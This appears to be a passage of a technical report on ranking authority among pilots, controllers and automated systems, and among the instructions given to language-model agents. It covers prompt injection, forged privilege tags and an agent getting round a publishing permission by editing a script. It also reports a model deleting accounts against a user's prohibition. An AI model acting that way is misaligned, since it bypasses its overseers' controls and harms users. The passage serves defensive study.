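Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said before, during or after it. The FAA now tells pilots to do this, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns that a crew is following an advisory must not give that crew contrary instructions, and is not responsible for keeping the aircraft away from others until, for example, it has returned to its assigned altitude. The advisory's priority over the controller therefore starts and ends at definite events, but it still depends on the controller receiving the crew's radio report.

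Engineers also made TCAS less dependent on pilots following its advisories. Earlier versions were weak at reversing advisories when both aircraft were climbing or descending together because only one pilot had followed TCAS. Version 7.1 detects this vertical chase and can reverse the advisories. It also replaces the message "Adjust vertical speed" with "Level off", because pilots had occasionally adjusted their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

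ACAS X is a family of systems that succeeds TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA has been developing the version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, since 2008, and that it works fully with existing units. ACAS Xa represents the other aircraft's possible future positions statistically and uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. It filters out many advisories when the risk is low, whereas TCAS would produce too many unnecessary alerts under plans to let aircraft fly closer together.

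Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa but do not require it. ICAO introduced ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). A regulation from the European Commission (2025) requires one of the two systems on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. The Commission adopted it on 17 February 2025, and it took effect the following month. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, considers ACAS Xa the only version of ACAS X so far shown to match TCAS in European airspace. Work on other versions continues, and in March 2026 the standards body EUROCAE published a draft standard for the helicopter version in its *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

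ACAS Xa uses probabilities to decide what to advise pilots, but its advisories presumably still take priority over the air traffic controller's instructions, since ICAO's standards put it in the same class as TCAS II. A designer can thus make a system's decisions more sensitive to context without changing its place in the order of priority.

### Overriding the pilot and overriding the machine

TCAS gives instructions that the pilot normally carries out, whereas the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes the controls itself. It is a form of runtime assurance in which the main controller is a human. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and repeatedly calculates whether a standard recovery, rolling upright and pulling up hard, would still clear the ground. When almost no time is left, it performs the recovery and then returns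 control to the pilot.

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the system in 2014. In 2016, the system pulled an aircraft out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning.

The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it avoid impeding the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. They ranked collision prevention last, though it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots fly low deliberately and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system waits until the last moment to act, which leaves pilots free to fly almost any manoeuvre they could still survive.

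The pilot can also cancel the recovery. In effect, she occupies two places in the ranking, because a deliberate override beats the machine, but her ordinary handling of the controls does not. An unconscious pilot cannot override the system by accident. A conscious but disoriented pilot can, so this order protects her against inattention better than against a mistaken belief. (Some airliners have an intermediate arrangement for two pilots, adding their side-stick inputs together unless one of them takes priority.)

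Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article also addresses the tendency to trust machines too much. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

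These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 does not directly govern civil aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems such as the F-16's.

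A right to override is most useful when the person has time to review the decision and has information that the machine lacks. A recruiter can reread an application that a program has rejected, but a driver has no time to review an emergency braking decision before the impact, and cancelling it by reflex may cause the crash. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Switching off a sorting program is usually safe, but cutting the power to a flying drone is not, so it matters that Article 14 refers to a safe state.

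### Claims that never win and rankings that go in circles

A ranking can be sensible for each decision and still, over a day, leave low-ranked messages unanswered, a problem computer scientists call starvation. Suppose the engineer can answer six messages an hour, always takes security messages first, and receives six of those every hour. She will never answer the documentation agent, even if its question would take her a minute.

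A common remedy is to raise a claim's priority as it waits. If a security message starts with 10 points, a documentation query starts with 2, and every message gains a point an hour, a query that has waited more than eight hours will come before a new security message. The query will eventually get an answer, but an urgent warning may be delayed. The company can limit such delays by exempting warnings about the most serious dangers from the scheme.

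Circular rankings arise when different people write rules for different pairs of agents, though each rule may look reasonable by itself. For example, the security department might rank the security agent above the coding agent, the product department might rank the coding agent above the documentation agent, and the legal department might rank the documentation agent above the security agent. If all three agents then make incompatible claims, none of them ranks highest.

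Such circles are easy to create. With one priority rule for each pair, three agents have eight possible sets of rules, two of which are circular. Four agents have 64 possible sets, 40 of which contain a circle. Departments don't choose rules at random, so these counts don't predict how often circles occur, but they show why checking each rule separately is not enough. A program can find any circle before the agents start by treating every rule as an arrow from the higher agent to the lower one and looking for a path that returns to its start. The Tupolev's manual had a circle of two, since one passage put the controller above TCAS and another put TCAS above the controller.

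### Priority inversion on Mars

A ranking without cycles can still produce the wrong order when agents share a resource. Soon after NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars in July 1997, its computer began to restart unexpectedly. The computer ran many tasks on one processor, and its operating system always chose the highest-ranked task that was ready to run.

A low-ranked task that handled weather data locked a shared part of the software. A high-ranked task that distributed data around the spacecraft needed the same lock and had to wait. The wait should have been short, but several medium-ranked tasks then became ready. They did not need the lock and outranked the weather task, so the processor ran them first. This kept the weather task from releasing the lock, so the high-ranked task had to wait for less important ones. When another task detected that the data distribution was late,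 it restarted the computer. A restart lost no data already collected, but it ended the activities planned for the rest of the day.

Computer scientists call this priority inversion. The usual remedy is priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the rank of the highest task waiting for it. If the weather task needs 2 more milliseconds and the medium-ranked tasks need 200, the high-ranked task waits 202 milliseconds without inheritance and only 2 with it. The operating system offered inheritance, but it was off for this lock. NASA's engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate system on Earth and sent the spacecraft a change that switched inheritance on.

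The same thing could happen during the release if the coding agent took the computer it shares with the documentation agent while the documentation agent had locked a file that the security agent needs. To prevent this delay, the documentation agent should inherit the security agent's priority until it releases the file. Inheriting priority does not resolve a deadlock like the one over the test environment, because a higher priority does not release the resource an agent is waiting for.

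### Predictability and blindness to context

The main advantage of a fixed order is that each agent can predict what the others will do without discussing it. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the resolution advisories and the collision, and TCAS assumes that a pilot begins the first manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves no time to compare the merits of two instructions. Engineers can also test a ranking thoroughly before anyone relies on it, because the same set of claims always gives the decision to the same agent.

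The drawback is that a ranking ignores how much is at stake. Suppose delaying the release would cost €40,000, while the open flaw has one chance in 1,000 of causing €1 million in damage before the engineer wakes up. The expected damage is only €1,000, but the security agent still wins because it ranks higher. The company could give the security agent priority only for flaws above a certain expected cost. It would then need reliable estimates of that cost, and the coding agent could no longer predict the outcome from the existence of a flaw alone.

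Exceptions involve the same trade-off. The BFU recommended that crews be allowed to disregard a resolution advisory only when following it would endanger the aircraft. The FAA also excuses a crew that has definitely seen the other aircraft and can be sure of staying clear of it. The FAA's exception lets the crew use information that TCAS may not have, but it relies on them to judge what they see. The Tupolev's crew had the Boeing's lights in sight almost a minute before the collision, but in the dark they could not reliably judge its altitude or path. Less than half a minute before the impact, their navigator said the Boeing was going to pass beneath them.

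## Ranking instructions given to language-model agents

Brooks's robot was wired so that a higher layer's command replaced a lower layer's, but a language model has no such wiring between its instructions. It receives one sequence of text and computes a continuation, which may be an answer or a command to another program (a tool). The software around the model, often called a harness, assembles the text before each step. For the coding agent, that text might include the company's standing rules, the engineer's request, a web page the agent looked up, a note saved last week and a message from the security agent.

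Markers show where each message begins and what role it has. The developer's rules usually arrive in a system message, requests in user messages, and results from other programs in tool messages. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text, and only training makes the model act on them. Without it, nothing would make the model treat "publish now" on a web page differently from the same words typed by an engineer. A ranking therefore has to come either from training or from software outside the model that checks its attempted actions.

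### The instruction hierarchy of 2024

In the usual ranking, which Eric Wallace and five colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each instruction takes the rank of the message that contains it, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The model should follow all instructions that do not conflict. For example, if the company's rules require British spelling and the engineer asks for short release notes, the agent should write short notes in British spelling.

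The ranking also defends against attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or file that the model will read. In both cases, an instruction from a lower-ranked source conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source, so a model that always followed the ranking would resist both attacks.

### The rankings OpenAI and Anthropic publish

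OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and publishes it in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. The 2024 version put the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, the user and tools, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By early 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the ranking had a level for guidelines below the user and rules for breaking ties within each level. Explicit instructions took precedence over implied ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones.

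OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Only the Spec can contain rules at the top level, called root. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and context alone can be enough to override a guideline. The principle that the model should control and report side effects has moved from root to user level. An engineer could presumably now tell a coding agent not to report the temporary files it deletes.

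OpenAI presents all this as an aim. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

The rank of a message from another AI agent depends on how the message arrives. Under the 2024 Spec, the model had to treat instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text as information by default. So if a security agent's message "stop the release" reaches a coding agent as a tool output, it is evidence of a flaw. The coding agent should still stop because the engineer using it wants a safe release, but it does not have to treat the message as an order. A company that wants the security agent to give orders has to say so in its own rules or send the agent's messages through a higher-ranked channel.

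Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It lists three kinds of "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, developers who build on its models, and end users. Anthropic may also issue guidelines on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity. Claude should put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's own interests generally come before those of developers and users. He finds it unclear how the guidelines rank among themselves.

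Developer and user are roles in a conversation, and a program can fill either one. A coding agent that sends Claude a task is acting as a user. An agent whose report Claude only reads does not have that role, and Claude presumably has no more obligation to obey it than to obey a web page.

### Up to twelve levels

Four or five levels are too few for some systems. In a group chat, an administrator, a moderator and an ordinary member all send user messages, but the company may want to rank them. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank single instructions instead of whole messages, in these steps:

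1. The harness gives each instruction a privilege number according to its source, following rules that the developer has set.
2. It encloses the instruction in a pair of tags that show the number.
3. It adds a general rule at the start: follow as many instructions as possible, let the lower number win a conflict, and let the later instruction win if the numbers are equal.
4. The model works out which instructions conflict and ignores the losers.

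Suppose the documentation agent receives four instructions about the release notes.

| Privilege | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Write in English | In force |
| 5 | Write in German | Loses to 2 |
| 7 | Write in French | Loses to 2 |
| 9 | Use fewer than 200 words | In force |

The instruction about length ranks lowest but still applies because it conflicts with no other instruction. A program computes the winning set by grouping instructions that no answer could satisfy together and keeping the highest-ranked one in each group.

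Two instructions can each conflict with a third but be compatible with each other. Suppose the first instruction is to publish nothing tonight, the second is to publish tonight, and the third is to keep the publishing server free for maintenance. The second conflicts with both of the others, but the agent should not drop the third for ranking below the second, because the first has already cancelled the second. A safer procedure is to go down the list from the top and keep each instruction that is compatible with those already kept.

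Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a test of 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program while following style instructions, such as how far to indent each line. Each of these tasks contains 12 style instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege, and about six of the instructions remain in force. The other 426 tasks come from 46 kinds of working agent and have up to seven levels of privilege. Zhang and colleagues assigned the privileges at random, so a model could not succeed by choosing the instruction that sounded more official.

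The best of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7 per cent of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.2 per cent. OpenAI had reported more than 99 per cent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a model passed a task only if it followed every winning instruction. A model that follows each of six instructions 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all six only 43 per cent of the time. Ranking the instructions was also difficult in itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant but went from six levels without conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts, accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

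Models scored higher when they reasoned more before answering. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5 per cent with no reasoning and 60.9 per cent with a high reasoning setting. All 13 models predate the paper's publication in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The way the harness wrote the ranks also affected the results, although it should not have. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores that gave the same order, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the programming tasks. When they then changed the scores by at most three, without changing the order, 16 per cent of GPT-5.4's results switched between pass and fail. Some of these results may have switched because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

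### What decides the winner in practice

When a model ignores its system message, the reason is hard to identify because the message usually comes first, has a special role and reads like a policy, and any of these could matter. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these factors with a test called WhoWins. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote its 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed every batch. Each scenario has up to five instructions that no single reply could satisfy together. The researchers kept the instructions' wording fixed and varied their position, role and source label. In one trial, the developer's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each required a different capitalization style. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which the 2024 hierarchy ranks below both the developer and the user.

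Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families. They ran most models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. The table gives the range within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Model family | First of two lines wins, same message | First of two lines wins, separate messages | Developer's policy, sent first, beats a later line |
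|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

When two instructions in the same message conflicted, every model usually followed the first. The tie-break rule that OpenAI adopted in early 2025, and that Zhang and colleagues use, instead gives priority to the later instruction. If a developer adds a correction at the end of a long system message, the models may therefore keep following the original instruction.

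OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. As the last column shows, it is the only family in which the developer's policy won most of these conflicts, though the policy still lost about a quarter of them in the larger model and more than a third in the smaller one. Training may explain the difference, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the family has only two models and its message format differs from Qwen's.

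In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the developer's policy over conflicting instructions less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message and labeled as the developer's. The gap appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues caution that this might be because the policy sat next to the tool descriptions, which are also in the system or developer message.

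Another test gave instructions explicit priority numbers from one to six. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed the numbers in 98.5 per cent of the replies that chose an option, but in only 87.1 per cent when the count included replies that did none of the things requested. No configuration kept even two priority levels in the right order in at least 95 per cent of its usable replies.

When the models settled a conflict between two instructions, they mentioned it or hedged in at most 2.92 per cent of replies. Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords, which would have missed unusual wording, but the true share is probably still small.

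Ranking instructions only in text makes an agent more likely to obey the higher-ranked one but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose a company's coding agent makes 200 corrections a day, ten of them involve a conflict with a security rule, and the agent obeys the rule in 95 per cent of those ten. It will break the rule about once every two days, usually without telling anybody. That may be tolerable for a rule about wording but not for one about publishing unsafe code. The company can reduce the risk by repeating its tests with the instructions in a different order, but it cannot test every message the agent will receive.

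### When a ranking overrides too much

The company may not have ranked the agent's sources. An agent's memory might hold the user's past preferences, while a "skill file" from the developer describes how to do a task. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, wrote 52 scenarios in which these two disagree and ran them repeatedly on three open-weight models. Without a rule of precedence, the models followed the skill file between 28 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of conflict.

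Pandey then added an instruction that the skill file must take absolute precedence. The two stronger models mostly complied but still followed the memory in up to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the type of conflict. The smallest model followed the skill file less often than before on questions of fact and procedure, though the drop could be due to chance.

In some scenarios, the user's memory prohibited an irreversible action, such as deleting accounts, while the skill file required it. The new instruction increased the share of these runs in which GPT-OSS-20B took the action from 28 to 90 per cent. A developer who writes such a rule to settle which server to use could unintentionally override the user's prohibitions as well.

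The rule fails here because it ranks each source as a whole, although authority over a decision consists of several rights. The developer could have the agent follow the skill file's procedure for a task but obey a prohibition on an irreversible step from either the file or the user. Neither source would then have to override the other in every case.

### Conflicts among several agents

Each agent in a team has its own system message and also receives requests from the others. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, point out that a team's success rate can hide an agent that has abandoned its role. They score each agent from one to five on pursuing the goal, keeping to its role, staying within its knowledge and obeying its constraints, then average the four scores. A security agent that scores 1 on constraints and 5 on everything else averages 4, the same as an agent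 with four 4s, even though it has seriously violated a constraint. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the average for finding a breach of authority.

Wan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on matching inputs with and without a conflict. The components that changed most were concentrated in the middle layers, around 19 to 23 in one small model and 18 to 22 in another. They retrained only those layers on examples in which the agent kept to its role. In one multi-agent framework, accuracy on medical questions then rose by 5.6 percentage points. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because an agent can answer more medical questions correctly without getting better at obeying the right source.

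A ranking that puts an agent's system message above requests from users and other agents does not settle a dispute between two agents of equal rank. If a company's security agent asks its documentation agent to remove a page and its coding agent asks for the page to be kept, the company needs a further rule, such as a separate rank for each agent or a vote.

### Rankings that change with the context

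A fixed ranking can also give the wrong answer when circumstances change. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her emails without any senders' names, and then asks who sent the one about a deadline. The agent should probably tell her despite the earlier instruction, because she is asking for the name herself. If she had instead asked for a second summary to send to a colleague, the agent should probably still leave the names out.

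*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's priorities with a priority graph, in which each point is an instruction or a value, such as accuracy. An arrow from A to B means that the model favours A when forced to choose between them in a given context. The arrow might run from creativity to accuracy for a novelist, and the other way for a researcher.

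These graphs can contain circles, like the departmental rules described earlier. The departments had written their rules down, so a program could search them for circles before work began. A priority graph instead describes choices that the model would make, and its arrows may change with every conversation, so a graph with no circles in testing could still have one in use.

Someone can also exploit this dependence by inventing a context in which the model ranks another value above safety. Tang and colleagues propose that the model check the claimed context with a trusted outside source before it does anything potentially harmful, and return to a safe default ranking if the claim proves false. They report no experiments. This verification should work best where good records exist. For example, an agent told that the engineer has declared an emergency and suspended the security check can consult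 the company's incident log. Claims about private events are harder to check, because the lack of a record doesn't show that a claim is false. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the facts will not settle a dispute about which of two values matters more.

### Permissions enforced by software

The company can enforce some rules in the harness instead of relying on the model's judgement. When the coding agent issues a command to publish, the harness verifies that the agent has the right to publish and that the security check is complete. If either condition fails, the harness blocks the command, whatever text led the agent to issue it.

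| | Learned ranking | Enforced permission |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Which instruction the model follows | Which commands take effect |
| Suitable question | Should the notes be in English or German? | May this agent publish? |
| Main weakness | The model may follow the wrong instruction without saying so | The designer must specify the forbidden actions in advance |

Permissions cannot replace the ranking entirely, because no list of permitted commands can determine whether a user would want a particular sentence in the release notes. Permissions can also leave gaps. If the coding agent may not publish but may edit a script that the publishing program runs every night, it can publish by changing the script. The designer has to consider what an agent could do with its permissions, as well as what each permission is called.

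The learned ranking also needs some protection outside the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put a high-privilege tag around a malicious instruction. If the harness removes such tags from every incoming web page and message before adding its own, outsiders cannot raise the privilege of their own text.

### Why delegation should not add authority

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. If the coding agent has no right to publish but can tell a helper to do so, the restriction on the coding agent is worthless. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with extensive rights uses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them. To prevent it, the harness can apply this rule:

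Helper's rights on the task = the rights the delegating agent holds, limited to those the task needs

Suppose the engineer is allowed to read, edit and publish, and she gives the coding agent the rights to read and edit. The coding agent then asks a helper to look for spelling mistakes, which only requires reading. Even if the helper is allowed to publish when it works for someone else, it may not publish on this task. Rights can therefore only stay the same or shrink with each delegation.

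Limits on money need different treatment from limits on actions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the October 2026 Model Spec, in which a model has $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. It may not exceed these limits even if doing so would benefit the user. Suppose it gives the flights to one helper and the hotel to another. If each helper gets the full budget, they could spend $8,000 together without either exceeding its limit. The model has to divide the money, perhaps into $2,500 and $1,500, though it can give both helpers the same deadline.

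As agents pass on an approval, they can also make it seem to cover more than the person approved. If the coding agent tells a publishing agent that the engineer has approved the release, the publishing agent has only a report of her approval. She may have approved an earlier version, or the coding agent may have misread her. The publishing program should look for her approval in a record that the coding agent cannot alter, and check that it refers to the version about to be published.

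An agent may still ask a better-qualified one for help. The company might authorize a release agent to publish and require it to check certain conditions first. The coding agent may then request publication, just as a junior doctor may ask a consultant to approve a treatment she cannot approve herself. But the release agent must decide on its own authority, and the request does not count as one of the conditions.

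## When an agent should act, ask or stay out

A release agent that has the right to publish must still decide whether to publish tonight, hold the release back, or ask the engineer first. The best choice depends on how likely the release is to be safe and how bad each mistake would be.

### The two thresholds

Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that a program should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected utility for the user than doing nothing. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

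Suppose an action is right only if some condition holds, for example that the user wants help or that the release is safe. Let p be the probability of that condition, given the evidence. Then:

Expected utility of acting = p × U(act, true) + (1 − p) × U(act, false)

Expected utility of not acting = p × U(don't act, true) + (1 − p) × U(don't act, false)

Plotted against p, both are straight lines, and they cross where the two options are equally good:

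p* = L / (L + B)

B is how much better acting is than not acting when the condition is true, and L is how much worse it is when the condition is false. If a wrong action loses three times as much as a right one gains, p* is 0.75, and the program should act only when the probability that the condition is true is above 0.75.

Asking adds a third line. It is usually better than acting wrongly, but not as good as acting rightly without a question, so it tends to be best at intermediate probabilities. For the software release, let p be the probability that the new version is safe:

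| | Safe | Unsafe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.15p |
| Release | 1 | 0 | p |

Holding back an unsafe version scores less than 1 because customers still have to wait for the new features. Asking scores a little less than the correct choice in each column because it takes some of the engineer's time and she may be wrong. The thresholds are where neighbouring options are equal:

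Hold or ask: 0.8 − 0.2p = 0.75 + 0.15p, so p = 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.143

Ask or release: 0.75 + 0.15p = p, so p = 0.75 / 0.85 = 0.882

The agent holds below 0.143, asks between 0.143 and 0.882, and releases above 0.882. If it had nobody to ask, it would release above 0.667, where the lines for holding and releasing cross.

The thresholds change with the utilities. If an unsafe release is worth −1 instead of 0, the upper threshold rises to 0.946. If the engineer is dealing with a failure elsewhere and interrupting her lowers the utility of asking by a further 0.1, the agent should ask only between 0.429 and 0.765. If that further reduction exceeds about 0.18, asking is never the best option. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generalises the calculation to any number of options and shows that an option can be ruled out when another is better at every probability.

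### LookOut

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Its text classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

Below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked an icon to start it. Between the thresholds, it asked whether she wanted help and withdrew if she didn't reply. Above the upper threshold, it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for her to correct. If it couldn't work out the day from the message, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Showing the week made mistakes less disruptive, so acting was worthwhile at a lower probability.

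LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is simpler, but it fixes the balance between the harm of an unwanted action and the harm of failing to help, although both vary during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should then be higher. It should be lower when the user is in a hurry and a failure to help matters more.

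Horvitz also recorded how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with a long message. The project shows that the rule can run in everyday software, but Horvitz does not report whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings faster or more accurately.

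### How much a question is worth

The table above simply assigned a utility to asking. An agent can instead calculate it from what the answer would change:

Value of a question = expected utility of the best choice after the answer − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of asking

Suppose the engineer always knows whether a release is safe. If p is 0.5, the agent's best choice without asking her is to hold, which is worth 0.7. With her answer, it would release the safe versions and hold the unsafe ones, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The question is therefore worth 0.2 before subtracting any penalty for asking. If p is 0.95, acting on her answer is worth 0.99 and releasing without asking is worth 0.95, so the question is worth 0.04. A question has no value as information if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

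*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind with language-model agents in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The rule consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds for each task. This is useful because hand-tuned thresholds must be retuned whenever the task changes.

A later comparison, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), was less favourable. It tested a similar gate, in which the model lists up to five interpretations of what the user wants and predicts the replies to up to four questions. The model then asks the best question if it would raise the probability of the leading interpretation enough. A policy with a limited budget of interruptions earned 3.0 to 4.2 points more reward than this gate at the same expected burden on the user. But the gate measured the gain in probability, not in utility, so it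 would ask as readily about the colour of an icon as about deleting a customer's data. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that simplification than against the full rule.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids relying on human judges by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. The agent has incomplete records, and an operator knows the missing facts. A program calculates how much worse the plan would be without each fact, so a question counts as unnecessary if the fact it asks for makes no difference, even if the question sounds sensible.

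An agent may also need something other than a fact from a person. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-4o that calls on people for their abilities, information or authority. Authority does not fit the calculation above, because even an agent that is certain of the answer needs approval for a decision it has no authority to make. In a study, 32 participants planned trips or outlined stories, and they report better results when the agent could call on the person than when the person led the work. However, the participants were not experts in either task, and the agent relied on the participants' own assessments of their abilities.

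### Learning to defer

LookOut asked what the user wanted, which only she could know. Other decisions have a correct answer, and the agent has to judge who is most likely to find it. Deferral means leaving the decision to another person or machine. A common shortcut is to defer whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, but this ignores how likely the other party is to be right. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of being right should not defer to somebody with a 50 per cent chance.

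In learning to defer, a model learns this comparison from past cases that record the correct answer and each expert's answer. With one expert, the aim is to minimise the average of:

Error = (1 − r) × [agent is wrong] + r × [expert is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A model cannot easily learn from this error count, because training changes the model in small steps. A small step usually doesn't change the count, so the count can't be used to tell which steps would reduce errors.

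Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore replaced the count with a smooth training loss. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended it to several experts. The model gives a score to every possible answer and every expert, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For each past case:

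Training loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − sum of log(share of expert j) over all the experts who were right

Suppose the correct decision was to hold a release, and the model had given "release" a share of 0.2, "hold" 0.3, the engineer 0.4 and the security agent 0.1. If the engineer was right and the security agent was wrong, the loss is −log 0.3 − log 0.4, or about 2.12 with natural logarithms. Training reduces this loss by raising the shares of "hold" and the engineer. In use, the model follows the largest share, so it would leave this case to the engineer.

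Verma and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the average of this loss also follows the best possible deferral rule, provided it is flexible enough to represent that rule. A simple model may not be flexible enough. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) cites an earlier proof that losses of this type can miss a pair of simple linear functions, one to classify and one to defer, even when that pair would make no errors.

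### Choosing among several experts

The best rule in Verma and colleagues' version picks whoever is most likely to be right. Consulting somebody may also cost time or money, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows a separate cost for each expert. If the total cost of choosing an expert is the chance of an error plus a fee, minimising it gives this rule:

Decider = the agent with the highest value of (probability of being right on this case − cost of consulting)

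| | Probability of being right | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Engineer | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Security agent | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

The engineer decides. Consulting her carries a penalty of 0.05, where one error counts as 1, so the company would accept one more mistake to avoid 20 consultations. If the penalty were above 0.06, the security agent would decide instead.

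The expert can be another model. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small medical text classifier read treatment outcomes from hospital records and deferred some cases to the language model GPT-5-nano. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier alone scored 0.887, GPT-5-nano alone 0.967, and the combination 0.980, with 16.8 per cent of cases deferred. When the classifier instead deferred every case in which its confidence was below 95 per cent, it deferred 26.2 per cent of cases and the combination scored 0.971. However, two other language models supplied the answers used for scoring, and human experts reviewed only 5 per cent of them, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with those models.

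With a human expert, the cost also depends on how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied Qwen language models that could send questions to an expert with a queue. The best policy is:

Defer if the model's probability of being right < 1 − (full cost of deferring / cost of an error)

The full penalty for asking the expert a question includes the delay it causes for later ones. The experiment set the penalty at 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review, which would put the threshold at 0.75 if no question had to wait. Waiting lowers the threshold to at most 0.69, and it falls further as the queue grows. A model should therefore answer some questions itself during a busy hour that it would hand over during a quiet one. The experiment had no human participants, and its simulated expert was always right.

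### Whether the probabilities are accurate

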